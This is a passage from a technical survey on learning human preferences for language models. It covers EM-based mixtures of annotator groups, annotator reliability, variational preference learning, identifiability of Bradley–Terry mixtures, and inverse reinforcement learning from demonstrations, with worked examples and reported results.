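EM-DPO had the largest margins, larger even than those from training on the true labels, and Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it may have found structure within the countries. The accuracies give this little support, since they rose in two countries and fell in two compared with ordinary DPO. The policies therefore widened the gap between answers without reliably ranking them better. Each country's score also comes from whichever policy in the set suits it best, which shows that a suitable policy exists but not that the system would choose it for a new user.

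*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses hard assignment with a separate reward model for each group. In its larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated the annotators by following written descriptions of each group's preferences. The training data came from 60 simulated users, half from each of two groups, and the base model was Tulu2-7B. After the fourth round, the algorithm had placed every user in the correct group on all three datasets.

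They also trained a single reward model without separating the groups. With equal numbers of users from both groups, it predicted their choices with 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy. With ten times as many users from one group, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. This matches their theoretical lower bound on how much a group loses when a single reward replaces its own. The bound grows as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinct. However, the EM runs they describe used equal groups, so it remains unclear whether EM would identify a minority that makes up only one in eleven users.

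### Careless annotators or different tastes

EM can also estimate how reliable annotators are. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on reward models that account for individual raters, credits Dawid and Skene (1979) with the classic mixture model for this purpose. In that model, the hidden variable is the correct answer to each question rather than the annotator's group.

Gupta and Narayanan apply the idea to comparisons. In their model, each pair has one true order, and each annotator has their own probability of reporting the reverse, called the flip probability. The inference step computes the probability of each true order from a ranking model and the annotators' choices, and the fitting step re-estimates the ranking model and the flip probabilities. Suppose the ranking model gives A and B equal probabilities of being better. An annotator with a flip probability of 0.1 chooses A, and two with flip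 probabilities of 0.4 choose B. The odds in favour of A are (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4)/(0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 4, so A is better with probability 0.8, although the majority chose B.

That method needs several people to judge the same pair, which rarely happens when chatbot users rate answers to their own questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, get around this by having two different models write the answers. If m is the probability that a careful user prefers the first model's answer, a user with attentiveness a, between 0 and 1, chooses it with probability

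1/2 + a · (m − 1/2).

With m = 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses the first model about 37 times in 50, while a user who clicks at random chooses it about 25 times. The EM algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users and then infers each user's level. The developer discards the least attentive users' data before training.

It is not always possible to separate a from m using the choices alone. For example, a user with a = 1 and m = 0.6 chooses the first model 60% of the time, and so does a user with a = 0.2 and m = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that m is the same for all users and that the developer knows it, for example from a few dozen expert judgements. Under these assumptions and some regularity conditions, they prove that the estimates approach the true parameters as the numbers of users and comparisons grow. This is stronger than EM's usual guarantee, and it holds because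 the expected log-likelihood has only one stationary point. The proof does not generally extend to users with different values of m.

The experiments simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each and trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO. The table gives the trained model's win rate against the model before training.

| Models that wrote the answers | m | All data | Filtered by inferred attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
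|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B for both | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the same model writes both answers, every user chooses each side half the time, so filtering has no effect. The gains in the other rows are encouraging, but the simulated users were either attentive or random, much as the algorithm assumes. A reward model made all the attentive users' choices, so none of them had unusual tastes.

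Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in values as well as in expertise, attention and consistency. Models with different hidden variables treat the annotator who chose A zero times out of four differently. A mixture of groups places them in a group that prefers B. If A always comes from the stronger model, the attentiveness formula gives them a value near zero, and the developer may discard their data. In Gupta and Narayanan's model, they could have a flip probability near 1, and their choices of B would count as evidence for A. EM raises the likelihood in each case, but a higher likelihood doesn't show whether a person is careless or has different preferences.

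### A network in place of the inference step

A small number of groups is a coarse description of human taste. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each user with a vector of numbers, z, instead. In variational preference learning (VPL), a network called the encoder takes several comparisons by one user and outputs a probability distribution over z. The reward model takes z as an extra input. Both networks train together to maximise

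average of log σ(r(x, y_w, z) − r(x, y_l, z)) − KL(encoder's distribution ‖ prior),

where the prior is a fixed distribution over z. This is the lower bound B again, with z in place of the group. EM closes the gap between the bound and the likelihood in every round by computing exact group probabilities. The encoder only approximates the corresponding distribution, so some of the gap normally remains. A training step can then raise the bound by shrinking the gap while the likelihood falls, so VPL lacks EM's guarantee. In return, it can adapt to a new user from a few comparisons without any retraining.

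Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users who judged chatbot answers by different criteria, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two types of user, a VPL reward model based on Llama2-7B reached 76.4% accuracy, compared with 47.2% for a single pooled reward. With GPT-2, the figures were 74.7% and 49.8% for two types, and 61.5% and 53.5% for four. They had removed pairs on which all users agreed, so with two types a pooled reward could hardly beat chance. VPL's advantage would be smaller on ordinary data. VPL still beat the pooled reward when they reversed a quarter of the choices given to the encoder at test time. When they reversed half, the choices contained no information about the user, and the advantage disappeared.

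VPL can also fail when its predictions stop depending on the user. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) documents VPL runs in which the encoder's output was informative at first but soon became almost identical to the prior for every user. This reduces the KL penalty to zero and leaves a pooled reward model. A developer can detect the problem by replacing z with random noise from the prior and checking whether the predicted choices change, which they barely did in the collapsed runs.

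*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a single model can infer a new person's reward from a few example comparisons in its input, without a separate encoder.

### One policy per group or one for everyone

Once EM has found the groups, a developer can train a policy for each. In the four-annotator example, with λ = 1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, one policy would produce A 87% of the time and the other 13%. Each group would usually get the response it prefers, but the developer must maintain several policies and work out which one suits each new user. The developer can identify the suitable policy by applying the formula for g_ik to a few of the user's choices.

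When a single policy has to serve everyone, Chakraborty and colleagues propose maximising the average reward of the worst-off group, following an egalitarian rule from social choice theory. Their training loop estimates each group's average reward under the current policy, then updates the policy to raise the lowest one. In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while maximising the worst-off group's reward produced reviews that were both positive and short.

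With Tulu2-7B, on the first of the three datasets, the policy beat the base model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A policy trained on a single reward from a 10-to-1 mix won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time; with an equal mix, the figures were 56.0% and 52.0%. The equal mix is the fairer comparison because the EM runs used equal groups. On the other two datasets, the advantage over the equal mix was about 1 to 3 points, too little to mean much with 50 test prompts. *MPO* (2025) adds that the method takes a lot of compute, since it needs several reward models and reinforcement learning updates, and that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable.

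Comparisons also cannot show which group is worse off, because they determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant. Suppose group one gives A a reward of 4 and B a reward of 0, while group two gives A 0 and B 2. Without the KL penalty, the worst-off rule chooses A one third of the time, and both groups average 4/3. Adding 4 to both of group two's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but the rule then always chooses A.

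Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by minimising the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the average reward it would get from its own best policy minus the average reward it gets from the shared policy. The constant cancels in this subtraction, and in the example the rule chooses A two thirds of the time with either version of group two's rewards. Their algorithm repeatedly trains a shared policy on weighted comparisons and increases the weight of groups with high regret. On the survey data, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for an even mixture of the group policies. These figures depend on the groups and rewards that EM-DPO inferred, so errors in the grouping would distort both the policy and its score.

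Regret still depends on the scale of each group's rewards. If one group chooses more consistently than another, its fitted reward gaps are larger, so it has more influence on the shared policy even if it cares no more about the outcome. Poddar and colleagues found that reward scales varied widely between users, which made policies harder to train. They replaced each reward with the answer's average probability of beating other answers, which lies between 0 and 1. This puts users on a common scale but doesn't measure how much an answer matters to them.

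## Choosing a starting point and checking that the groups can be recovered

EM can return the wrong groups because it stops at a poor solution when another fits the data better, or because several solutions fit equally well and no algorithm could choose between them. The two failures look alike in a single run because the likelihood levels off in both. A better starting point can fix the first, but only different data or an extra assumption can fix the second.

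### Starts that EM cannot leave

In the example where four annotators chose A four, three, one and zero times out of four, two groups that both start with a choice rate of 0.5 stay at that rate. Each annotator's choices are equally probable under either group, so every membership probability is 0.5. The fitting step then gives each group half of each annotator's choices, or 4 choices of A out of 8, and returns a rate of 0.5 again. The log-likelihood stays at −11.09, compared with −8.76 at the solution EM reaches from 0.6 and 0.4. Any other pair of equal starting rates, such as 0.6 and 0.6, moves to 0.5 in one round and stays there.

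This fixed point is a saddle point, and moving the two rates slightly apart raises the likelihood. Near 0.5, each round multiplies the gap between the rates by about 2.5. Starting from rates of 0.51 and 0.49, group one's rate rises to 0.525, 0.56, 0.65, 0.78 and then 0.85 over five rounds. The first round raises the log-likelihood by only 0.025, so a developer who stops as soon as the gains look small would stop far too early.

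The same tie arises in EM-DPO. It starts with K copies of one language model and equal group weights, so the copies would all train on identically weighted comparisons. Chidambaram and colleagues break the tie by starting from the assignments of k-means, which sorts points into K clusters around their averages, so that the copies differ from the first round onward.

A local maximum is harder to escape than a saddle point. Suppose three types of annotator, in equal numbers, compare the same two answers 50 times each and choose A 5, 15 and 45 times. EM started at rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 finds groups at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, which describe the annotators well. But if it starts at 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, the first two types both go to the low group, since their average rate is 0.2, and the third is shared between the two high groups. Moving the high groups to 0.91 and 0.89 doesn't help, because all their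 annotators chose A 45 times out of 50, so both groups return to 0.9 in the next round. With one annotator of each type, the log-likelihood is about −68.2 at this solution and −66.3 at the better one, and the difference grows in proportion to the number of annotators.

### What theory says about where EM stops

Wu (1983) proved that if the likelihood has a single peak and meets certain regularity conditions, EM converges to that peak, as Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu (2014) summarise in *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm*. Mixtures fail the single-peak condition because swapping the names of two different groups gives a second peak of the same height. For mixtures, the general guarantee covers only convergence to a stationary point, where the likelihood has zero slope, and this can be a saddle point or a poor local maximum.

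Later work gives sharper answers, mostly for mixtures of Gaussians, where each group produces points scattered in a bell curve around a centre and EM estimates the centres. None of the Gaussian theorems below covers human choices. Fang and colleagues call Bradley–Terry mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze", so the Gaussian results are only a guide to what can go wrong with preferences.

Balakrishnan and colleagues give conditions under which, with unlimited data, each round of EM shrinks the distance to the best solution by a constant factor, if EM starts inside a certain ball around that solution. They treat each round as a slightly disturbed version of an idealised update that is a contraction near the solution. With finite data, EM ends up only close to the solution. They apply the theory to two Gaussians, regression with missing inputs, and mixtures of regressions. The last of these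 resembles a preference mixture because each hidden group has its own weights, but the outcomes are continuous measurements. For the two Gaussians, the centres must be far enough apart, and the ball grows with the distance between them.

Xu, Hsu and Maleki (2016), in *Global Analysis of Expectation Maximization for Mixtures of Two Gaussians*, showed that with unlimited data and two groups of equal weight and known spread, EM finds both true centres from almost every start, however close together the centres are. It fails only if the two initial centres coincide or the line between them is exactly perpendicular to the line between the true centres. Both estimates then converge to the midpoint of the true centres, much as both choice rates stayed at 0.5 above. A random start avoids these cases with probability one, but EM may converge slowly from a nearly perpendicular start.

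Random starts lose this protection with three or more Gaussians. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, refuted Srebro's conjecture that unlimited data would remove all bad local maxima when the groups have equal weights and the same spread in every direction. In their example, two true centres are fairly close together and a third is far away. The likelihood has a local maximum near the arrangement where one fitted centre sits between the close pair and the other two both fit the distant one, as in the 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 solution. They prove that such a maximum can be arbitrarily worse than the best solution.

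Jin and colleagues then asked how often EM falls into such traps when its initial centres are random data points. They built a mixture whose K centres form two distant clusters, each of which divides into two smaller clusters, and so on. Once both clusters contain a fitted centre, EM cannot move centres between them, so it succeeds only if each cluster starts with the right number. The probability of failure is at least 1 − e^(−cK) for some constant c. With exact binomial probabilities, their argument gives a chance of success of at most 50% for 4 groups, 8% for 8 and 0.1% for 16. With 16 groups, a developer would need more than 800 random starts on average to find the best solution once. Jin and colleagues designed this mixture to be difficult, so ordinary data may need far fewer starts.

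They found the same failure rate for a version of EM that takes one gradient step per round, as a developer might when training a neural network. They also proved that this version almost never converges to a saddle point of the usual kind, so the poor solutions it reaches are most likely local maxima.

### When different groups fit equally well

If each annotator compares A and B only once, as the 100 people did, and the choices split evenly, the data fit any two equal-sized groups whose rates of choosing A average 0.5. Groups with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 fit exactly as well as a single group at 0.5, and adding annotators wouldn't distinguish the two cases. The difference matters because separate policies would help the two groups but would be pointless for the single one.

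Several choices by the same person can distinguish the two populations. The table gives the probability that an annotator chooses A every time, for these two populations and a third.

| Choices per annotator | One group at 0.5 | Equal groups at 0.9 and 0.1 | 39% always choose A, 61% choose it at a rate of 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 39.4% |

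Two choices per person are enough to rule out the single group, but separating the other two populations requires a third. The extra choices help only if the dataset records which ones came from the same person.

Comparing more items does not always help either. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from earlier papers. In one version, half of a first population like items 1 and 2 and choose either of them over any other item 75% of the time, while the other half dislike both to the same degree. In a second population, half like item 1 and dislike item 2, and the other half have the reverse tastes. Every pair of items splits evenly in both populations, so single choices cannot show whether the people who like item 1 also like item 2.

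The reason is that σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1, so equal numbers of people with opposite tastes will, taken together, choose each option half the time in every comparison. The same problem arises when the groups are unequal. Suppose 60% of people have one set of tastes and 40% have exactly the opposite. If a member of the majority chooses A with probability s, the overall rate is 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s. The rate is the same in a population where 20% share the majority's tastes and 80% have no preference, because 0.2s + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.2s. A developer who sees only one choice per person therefore can't tell a large, strongly opposed minority from widespread indifference.

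### Do annotators need to choose among three answers?

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless prove that two-group Bradley–Terry mixtures with at least five items are generically identifiable. This means that the choice rates determine both groups' scores and weights, up to swapping the group names, except on a set of parameter values with measure zero. Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost surely fall outside this set.

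Four items are too few because the model has more unknowns than choice rates. With n items, each of the two groups has n − 1 free scores, and the group weight adds one more unknown, for a total of 2n − 1. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs gives one choice rate. Four items therefore give six rates for seven unknowns, while five give ten rates for nine. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry to show that checking one suitable case establishes uniqueness for almost all others. They checked that case by computer and extended the proof to more items by induction.

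Chidambaram and colleagues seem to contradict this. They call binary comparisons insufficient for learning diverse preferences "regardless of dataset size" and recommend asking annotators to choose among three answers. Different data per annotator doesn't explain the apparent conflict, because both results assume that each person makes one choice between two items.

| Result | Observed per annotator | Assumed about tastes | Can the tastes be recovered? |
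|---|---|---|---|
| Chidambaram and colleagues, binary | One choice between two | Any distribution | Not in every case |
| Zhang and colleagues | One choice between two | Two groups, at least five items | In almost all cases |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, ternary | One choice among three | Any distribution without very heavy tails | Yes, with varied enough answers |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, repeated | Many varied choices between two | Any distribution | Yes, person by person |

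The results are compatible. Chidambaram and colleagues show that choices don't identify every possible distribution of tastes. Their counterexample, two equal groups with exactly opposite tastes, belongs to the exceptional set that Zhang and colleagues exclude. The theorem for almost all cases also assumes exactly two groups, whereas the ternary result covers any number.

With finite data, groups can be hard to recover even when they fall outside the excluded set of measure zero. Groups with nearly opposite tastes produce choice rates close to those of the exceptional cases, and it takes about 10,000 choices to distinguish a rate of 51% from 50% with reasonable confidence. The theorem also applies to a fixed list of items that people compare repeatedly, while chatbot annotators mostly see new answers.

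A third answer helps because opposite tastes no longer cancel. Suppose one group gives three answers scores of ln 3, 0 and 0, and the other gives them −ln 3, 0 and 0. When people compare the first answer with either of the others, the groups choose it 75% and 25% of the time, which averages 50%, the same as for people with no preferences. When they choose among all three, the groups choose it 3/5 and 1/7 of the time, which averages 37%, compared with 33% for people with no preferences.

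The general ternary result comes from econometrics (Fox and colleagues, 2012). It assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the features vary enough across answers, and that the answers people see don't depend on their tastes. Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users. Each user had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made one choice between short self-descriptions. The table gives the accuracy of the best policy for each personality.

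| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with true personality labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choosing among three helped most for the opposite personalities, as the theory predicts. Accuracy was still far below that of training on the true labels, although that training also used more data. Part of the gain may come from extra information, because each choice among three rules out two descriptions instead of one.

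Ternary choices are therefore useful when each person answers only once, but they aren't always necessary. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that many varied binary choices identify a person's tastes, but object that the number needed grows with the number of parameters in the reward model. That objection applies to recovering each person's full reward function. Sorting people into a few groups can take far fewer choices, as the three repeated choices in the earlier table show. Chidambaram and colleagues themselves used 32 binary choices per user in their experiment on survey questions.

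### Choosing a start and using restarts

The simplest precaution is to run EM from several random starts and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. Restarts also help distinguish the two kinds of failure. If runs end at different likelihoods, some stopped at poor solutions. If several runs share the highest likelihood but describe different groups, those groups fit the data equally well, and the data give no basis for choosing between them. This happens, for example, with one choice per annotator and an even split. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because with many groups all the runs may have missed the best solution.

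Clustering the annotators first takes little compute, but the evidence that it improves the final groups is weak. Chidambaram and colleagues did not compare k-means with other starting points, and they warn that EM is sensitive to where it starts and may converge to a saddle point. They suggest annotators' demographics or a language model's judgements as alternatives. They also tested a baseline that clustered users once, by the average text embedding of the answers they preferred, and then trained a policy on each cluster. On the survey data, the baseline's accuracy was within one percentage point of EM-DPO's in all four countries, so the EM rounds added little to the policies' ability to rank answers, although EM-DPO had larger reward margins.

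Spectral and moment-based methods estimate the groups from averages and correlations in the data, and EM then refines the estimate. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite good results from this combination on mixtures of regressions, and Jin and colleagues recommend it for Gaussians. For preferences, Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Oh and Shah (2014) that relies on how choices vary together. It needs several comparisons known to come from the same group, so it can't be used on a dataset with one anonymous choice per person.

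Annealing makes the early rounds less decisive. The inference step raises the probability of each annotator's choices to a power t below 1 before computing memberships, and the developer gradually increases t to 1. In the four-annotator example, a round that starts near 0.5 multiplies the gap between the groups by 2.5t instead of 2.5. If t is below 0.4, the groups drift together, so the developer must add small random changes to let them separate later. Annealing can reduce dependence on the starting point, but it doesn't guarantee the best solution, and it can't help when different groupings fit the data equally well.

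Collecting more choices per person partly addresses both failures. It can rule out alternatives that single choices leave open, and it makes memberships more certain. However, it does not remove local maxima, as in the 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 example, where the annotators made 50 choices each.

### Choosing the number of groups

The likelihood of the training data cannot determine the number of groups. An extra group can always copy an existing one, so the best achievable likelihood never falls as K grows. A developer can instead set some annotators aside, fit mixtures with different values of K to the rest, and compute how well each predicts the held-out annotators' choices. For held-out annotator i, the score is

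log Σ_k w_k · Π_j σ(d_ijk).

Summing over groups accounts for not knowing which group an annotator belongs to. Holding out all of an annotator's comparisons tests whether the groups describe new annotators, while holding out single comparisons mainly tests predictions for annotators already in the training data. If two values of K score about equally well, the smaller one is safer because the data don't support the extra group. If each annotator makes only one choice, this test can't distinguish groups with choice probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 from a single group with a probability of 0.5.

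Chidambaram and colleagues chose the number of groups, K, using validation data from a small, diverse set of users. Accuracy showed no trend as K changed, while reward margins peaked at K = 4 or rose only slightly beyond it, so they used four groups for both datasets. Four matches the number of countries in the survey data, but the personality data had only three types of user. Their measure also favours larger values of K, because it takes the best policy's score for each type of user, and adding a policy can't lower that score. Memory use grows in proportion to K, which limits K in practice.

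### Empty, swapped and unused groups

A group whose weight reaches zero never regains members, because its membership probabilities are proportional to its weight. With hard assignment, an empty group also has no comparisons to train on. The developer can remove the group, which may be right if K was too large, or restart it from annotators whose choices the mixture predicts badly. Restarting also works for duplicate groups. In the 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 example, restarting one of the 0.9 groups from the annotators who chose A 15 times leads EM to the better solution.

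Groups can also swap names between runs, a problem known as label switching. K groups have K! orderings, or 24 for four groups, all with the same likelihood. This is harmless within a run, but it can invalidate comparisons between runs. If group one has a rate of 0.87 in one run and 0.13 in another, averaging the two gives 0.5, which describes neither group. Developers should match groups by the choices they predict before averaging them or measuring how much they have changed.

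Finally, all the groups may predict the same choices, so that knowing someone's group doesn't help predict what they will choose. A similar collapse occurs in VPL when the reward model ignores the user vector z. A developer can investigate by pushing the groups apart and running EM again. If the likelihood rises above its old value, the first run was stuck with identical groups. If the groups drift back together although each person made many choices, the annotators probably share the same tastes, at least those the reward model can express. If the groups stay apart but the likelihood is no higher than before, the developer cannot tell from the data whether the groups exist.

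## Alternating reward and policy when learning from demonstrations

People can also show what they want by doing it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations, such as recorded robot movements or well-written answers. It starts with an initial reward, which is the target here, and alternates between two steps. The fitting step trains a policy on the current reward, and the inference step corrects the reward by comparing the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations.

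The policy produces new behaviour in every round while the demonstrations stay fixed. The loop can still have one fixed objective, the likelihood of the demonstrations, much as EM does.

### The maximum-entropy gradient

If every action has a reward of zero, all behaviour is equally good, so a zero reward is consistent with any demonstrations. IRL therefore needs a rule for choosing among rewards. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, considers all policies whose average features match those of the demonstrations and picks the most random one. Features are measurable properties of behaviour, such as speed or distance from a wall. For a single choice, the resulting policy is

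π(a) = exp(r(a)) / Σ_b exp(r(b)).

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(a) = w·f(a). The log-probability of a demonstrated action a is then w·f(a) − log Σ_b exp(w·f(b)), and its derivative with respect to w is f(a) − Σ_b π(b)·f(b). Averaging over the demonstrations gives

gradient = demonstrated features − the policy's features.

The update raises the reward for whatever the demonstrator does more often than the policy, and it stops when the two averages match.

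Suppose a demonstrator chooses A over B in 8 of 10 cases. The only feature is 1 for A and 0 for B, so w is the reward gap between them. Starting from w = 0, the policy chooses A half the time and the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With a step size of 4, the first update sets w to 1.2, and the loop continues as follows:

| Reward gap w | Policy's rate of choosing A | Gradient | Next w |
|---|---|---|---|
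| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 1.20 |
| 1.20 | 0.769 | 0.031 | 1.33 |
| 1.33 | 0.790 | 0.010 | 1.37 |
| 1.39 (limit) | 0.800 | 0 | 1.39 |

The limit is ln 4, the same gap the Bradley–Terry model gives for 8 wins out of 10. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), points out that the two methods coincide when there are only two actions. With more actions, IRL compares the demonstrated action with every action the policy might have taken, while a preference comparison involves one rejected alternative.

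In a task with many steps, an action also affects which states come next. Let V(s) be the most that any policy can obtain from state s onwards, counting both reward and entropy and discounting each later step by a factor γ below 1. The maximum-entropy policy satisfies

log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γ · (average V of the next state) − V(s).

Adding up these terms along the demonstrations, with the same discounting, cancels every V except the one at the start. The average log-likelihood is therefore the demonstrations' average discounted reward minus V(start), ignoring a term for the environment's randomness that does not depend on the reward. Because the policy is already optimal, small adjustments to it do not change V(start) to first order, so a small change in w affects V(start) only through the rewards the policy collects. The gradient is again the demonstrated features minus the policy's features,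 now summed over whole trajectories.

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, prove this formula for nonlinear rewards too, with the gradient of the reward in place of the features. They also prove that when the reward is linear in the features, the maximum-likelihood problem is concave and equivalent to the maximum-entropy problem.

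### Policy and reward at different speeds

The gradient formula requires the policy that is optimal for the current reward. Early algorithms therefore ran a nested loop, fully optimising a policy within every reward update. If the reward needs 1,000 updates and training a policy takes 5,000 steps, the total is 5 million steps. Most of those steps train policies for rewards that the next update replaces.

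A single-loop method improves the policy a little, updates the reward a little, and repeats. This takes less computation, but the policy lags behind the reward, so the gradient uses features from a policy that doesn't match the current reward. In the two-action example, suppose each round moves the policy's log-odds of choosing A only a tenth of the way towards w. With a step size of 4, the updates keep raising w because the policy still chooses A too rarely, and w reaches about 4.2, three times its correct value, before it starts to fall. With a step size of 0.1, the policy keeps up and w doesn't overshoot, but it takes about 200 rounds to get close to ln 4.

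Zeng and colleagues use the same remedy in general: the policy moves fast and the reward slowly. Their policy update is a contraction when the reward is fixed, which gives a bound of the form

new lag ≤ γ · old lag + C · (size of the last reward change),

where the lag measures how far the policy's value estimates are from those of the optimal policy, and C is a constant. If γ = 0.9 and the last term is always 0.01, the lag settles at 0.1 or less. Halving the reward steps halves this bound.

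Their convergence theorem mainly assumes that the influence of the starting state decays geometrically under any policy, and that the reward function has a bounded gradient that changes smoothly with the parameters. For a run of K rounds, the reward's step size is a constant divided by √K. The average squared gradient of the likelihood and the average gap between the current policy and the optimal one for the current reward then both have upper bounds proportional to 1/√K.

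With a nonlinear reward, the loop approaches a stationary point, which may not be the best solution, as in EM. If the reward is linear, the objective is concave, so every stationary point is a global maximum. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends the theory to neural-network rewards, but its guarantees hold only for sufficiently wide networks.

The 2022 theorem assumes exact value estimates, while the experiments used approximate ones. Zeng and colleagues gave each algorithm a single expert trajectory in five simulated robot tasks. Their method, with a reward that depended on states and actions, reached 80% to 98% of the expert's score. Copying the demonstrated actions never exceeded 13%. However, f-IRL, an earlier IRL method without a convergence proof, reached 77% to 98%, so the method with the proof performed only slightly better.

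### Fitting demonstrations and comparisons together

RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates demonstrations, and then fits a reward to comparisons alone. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, fit one reward to both kinds of data. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), maximises

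m · log-likelihood of demonstrations + log-likelihood of comparisons,

where m weights the demonstrations. The policy inside the first term must be the best one for the current reward under a KL penalty. Each reward update combines the IRL gradient with the Bradley–Terry gradient, and a policy update follows. With m = 0, the reward no longer depends on the policy, and the method reduces to ordinary RLHF. Li and colleagues prove the same 1/√K rate of convergence to a stationary point.

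An example with two equally good answers illustrates the benefit of joint fitting. The 100 demonstrations split evenly between them, but one answer happens to win 6 of 10 comparisons. Joint fitting pools the counts and chooses that answer 56/110, or 51%, of the time. RLHF with λ = 1 multiplies the imitation policy's even odds by 1.5 and chooses it 60% of the time, so the 10 comparisons influence the result more than the 100 demonstrations do.

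This example favours joint fitting because its goal is to estimate a choice rate. RLHF is meant to produce answers better than the average demonstration, so choosing more sharply than the demonstrators did can be an advantage. Pooling also assumes that people write answers in proportion to how strongly they would prefer them, but people who write poorly may still judge answers well.

Li and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model with 10,000 demonstrations from HH-RLHF. A separate reward model scored the results, averaged over three runs:

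| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Joint loss directly on the policy | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AIHF, alternating reward and policy | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Alternation made a large difference here, since the direct joint loss used the same data. It mattered much less for Mistral-7B, trained on about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 63.2% for DPO, 64.3% for the direct joint loss and 64.8% for AIHF. The direct joint loss, which does not alternate, achieved most of AIHF's gain over DPO. Hardware limits also forced Li and colleagues to replace reinforcement learning in the larger runs with DPO on newly generated answers.

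The joint reward model ranked answers correctly 72.6% of the time on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 71.2% for a model fitted only to comparisons. The improvement came almost entirely from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%.

### Language models with demonstrations alone

A developer without preference comparisons can treat demonstrations as preferred answers and the current policy's answers as rejected ones, refitting the reward as the policy changes. Zeng, Viano and colleagues tested this on a Mistral-7B model that had already been trained to imitate the demonstrations. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. SPIN, a related method that updates the policy without a separate reward model, scored 6.16 after one round and 3.29 after two. Two rounds are too few to show whether either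 method converges.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the reward to eight readable features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. Its method, PARED, trains a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's answers, and rewards the policy for answers that look like demonstrations. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 rather than humans wrote the demonstrations, in versions for adults and for children. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained Qwen2.5-3B model to the original, excluding ties.

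| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Imitation, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 82.0% | not reported |
| Imitation, then helpfulness and harmlessness scores as reward | 73.8% | not reported |

With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED alone did worse than imitation, but it improved a model that had already been trained to imitate them. Maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores made that model worse, which suggests that the learned weights mattered. PARED's advantage over DPO is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

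With a classifier reward, the loop can also converge without producing a useful reward. If the policy came to match the demonstrations in every feature, the best classifier would give every answer a probability of one half. The reward would then be constant, so it could not be used to train a new policy.

### Why convergence does not settle the reward

Suppose a road forks, with a library on the right and a bakery on the left, and a person goes right 80% of the time. A reward of ln 4 explains this whether it is given for reaching the library or for turning right. Both rewards give the demonstrations the same likelihood, so IRL could converge to either one. If the two buildings swap places, the policy for the first reward usually goes left, while the policy for the second still usually goes right.

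The same ambiguity arises in longer tasks. For any function Φ of the state, a developer can replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + γ · (average Φ of the next state) − Φ(s).

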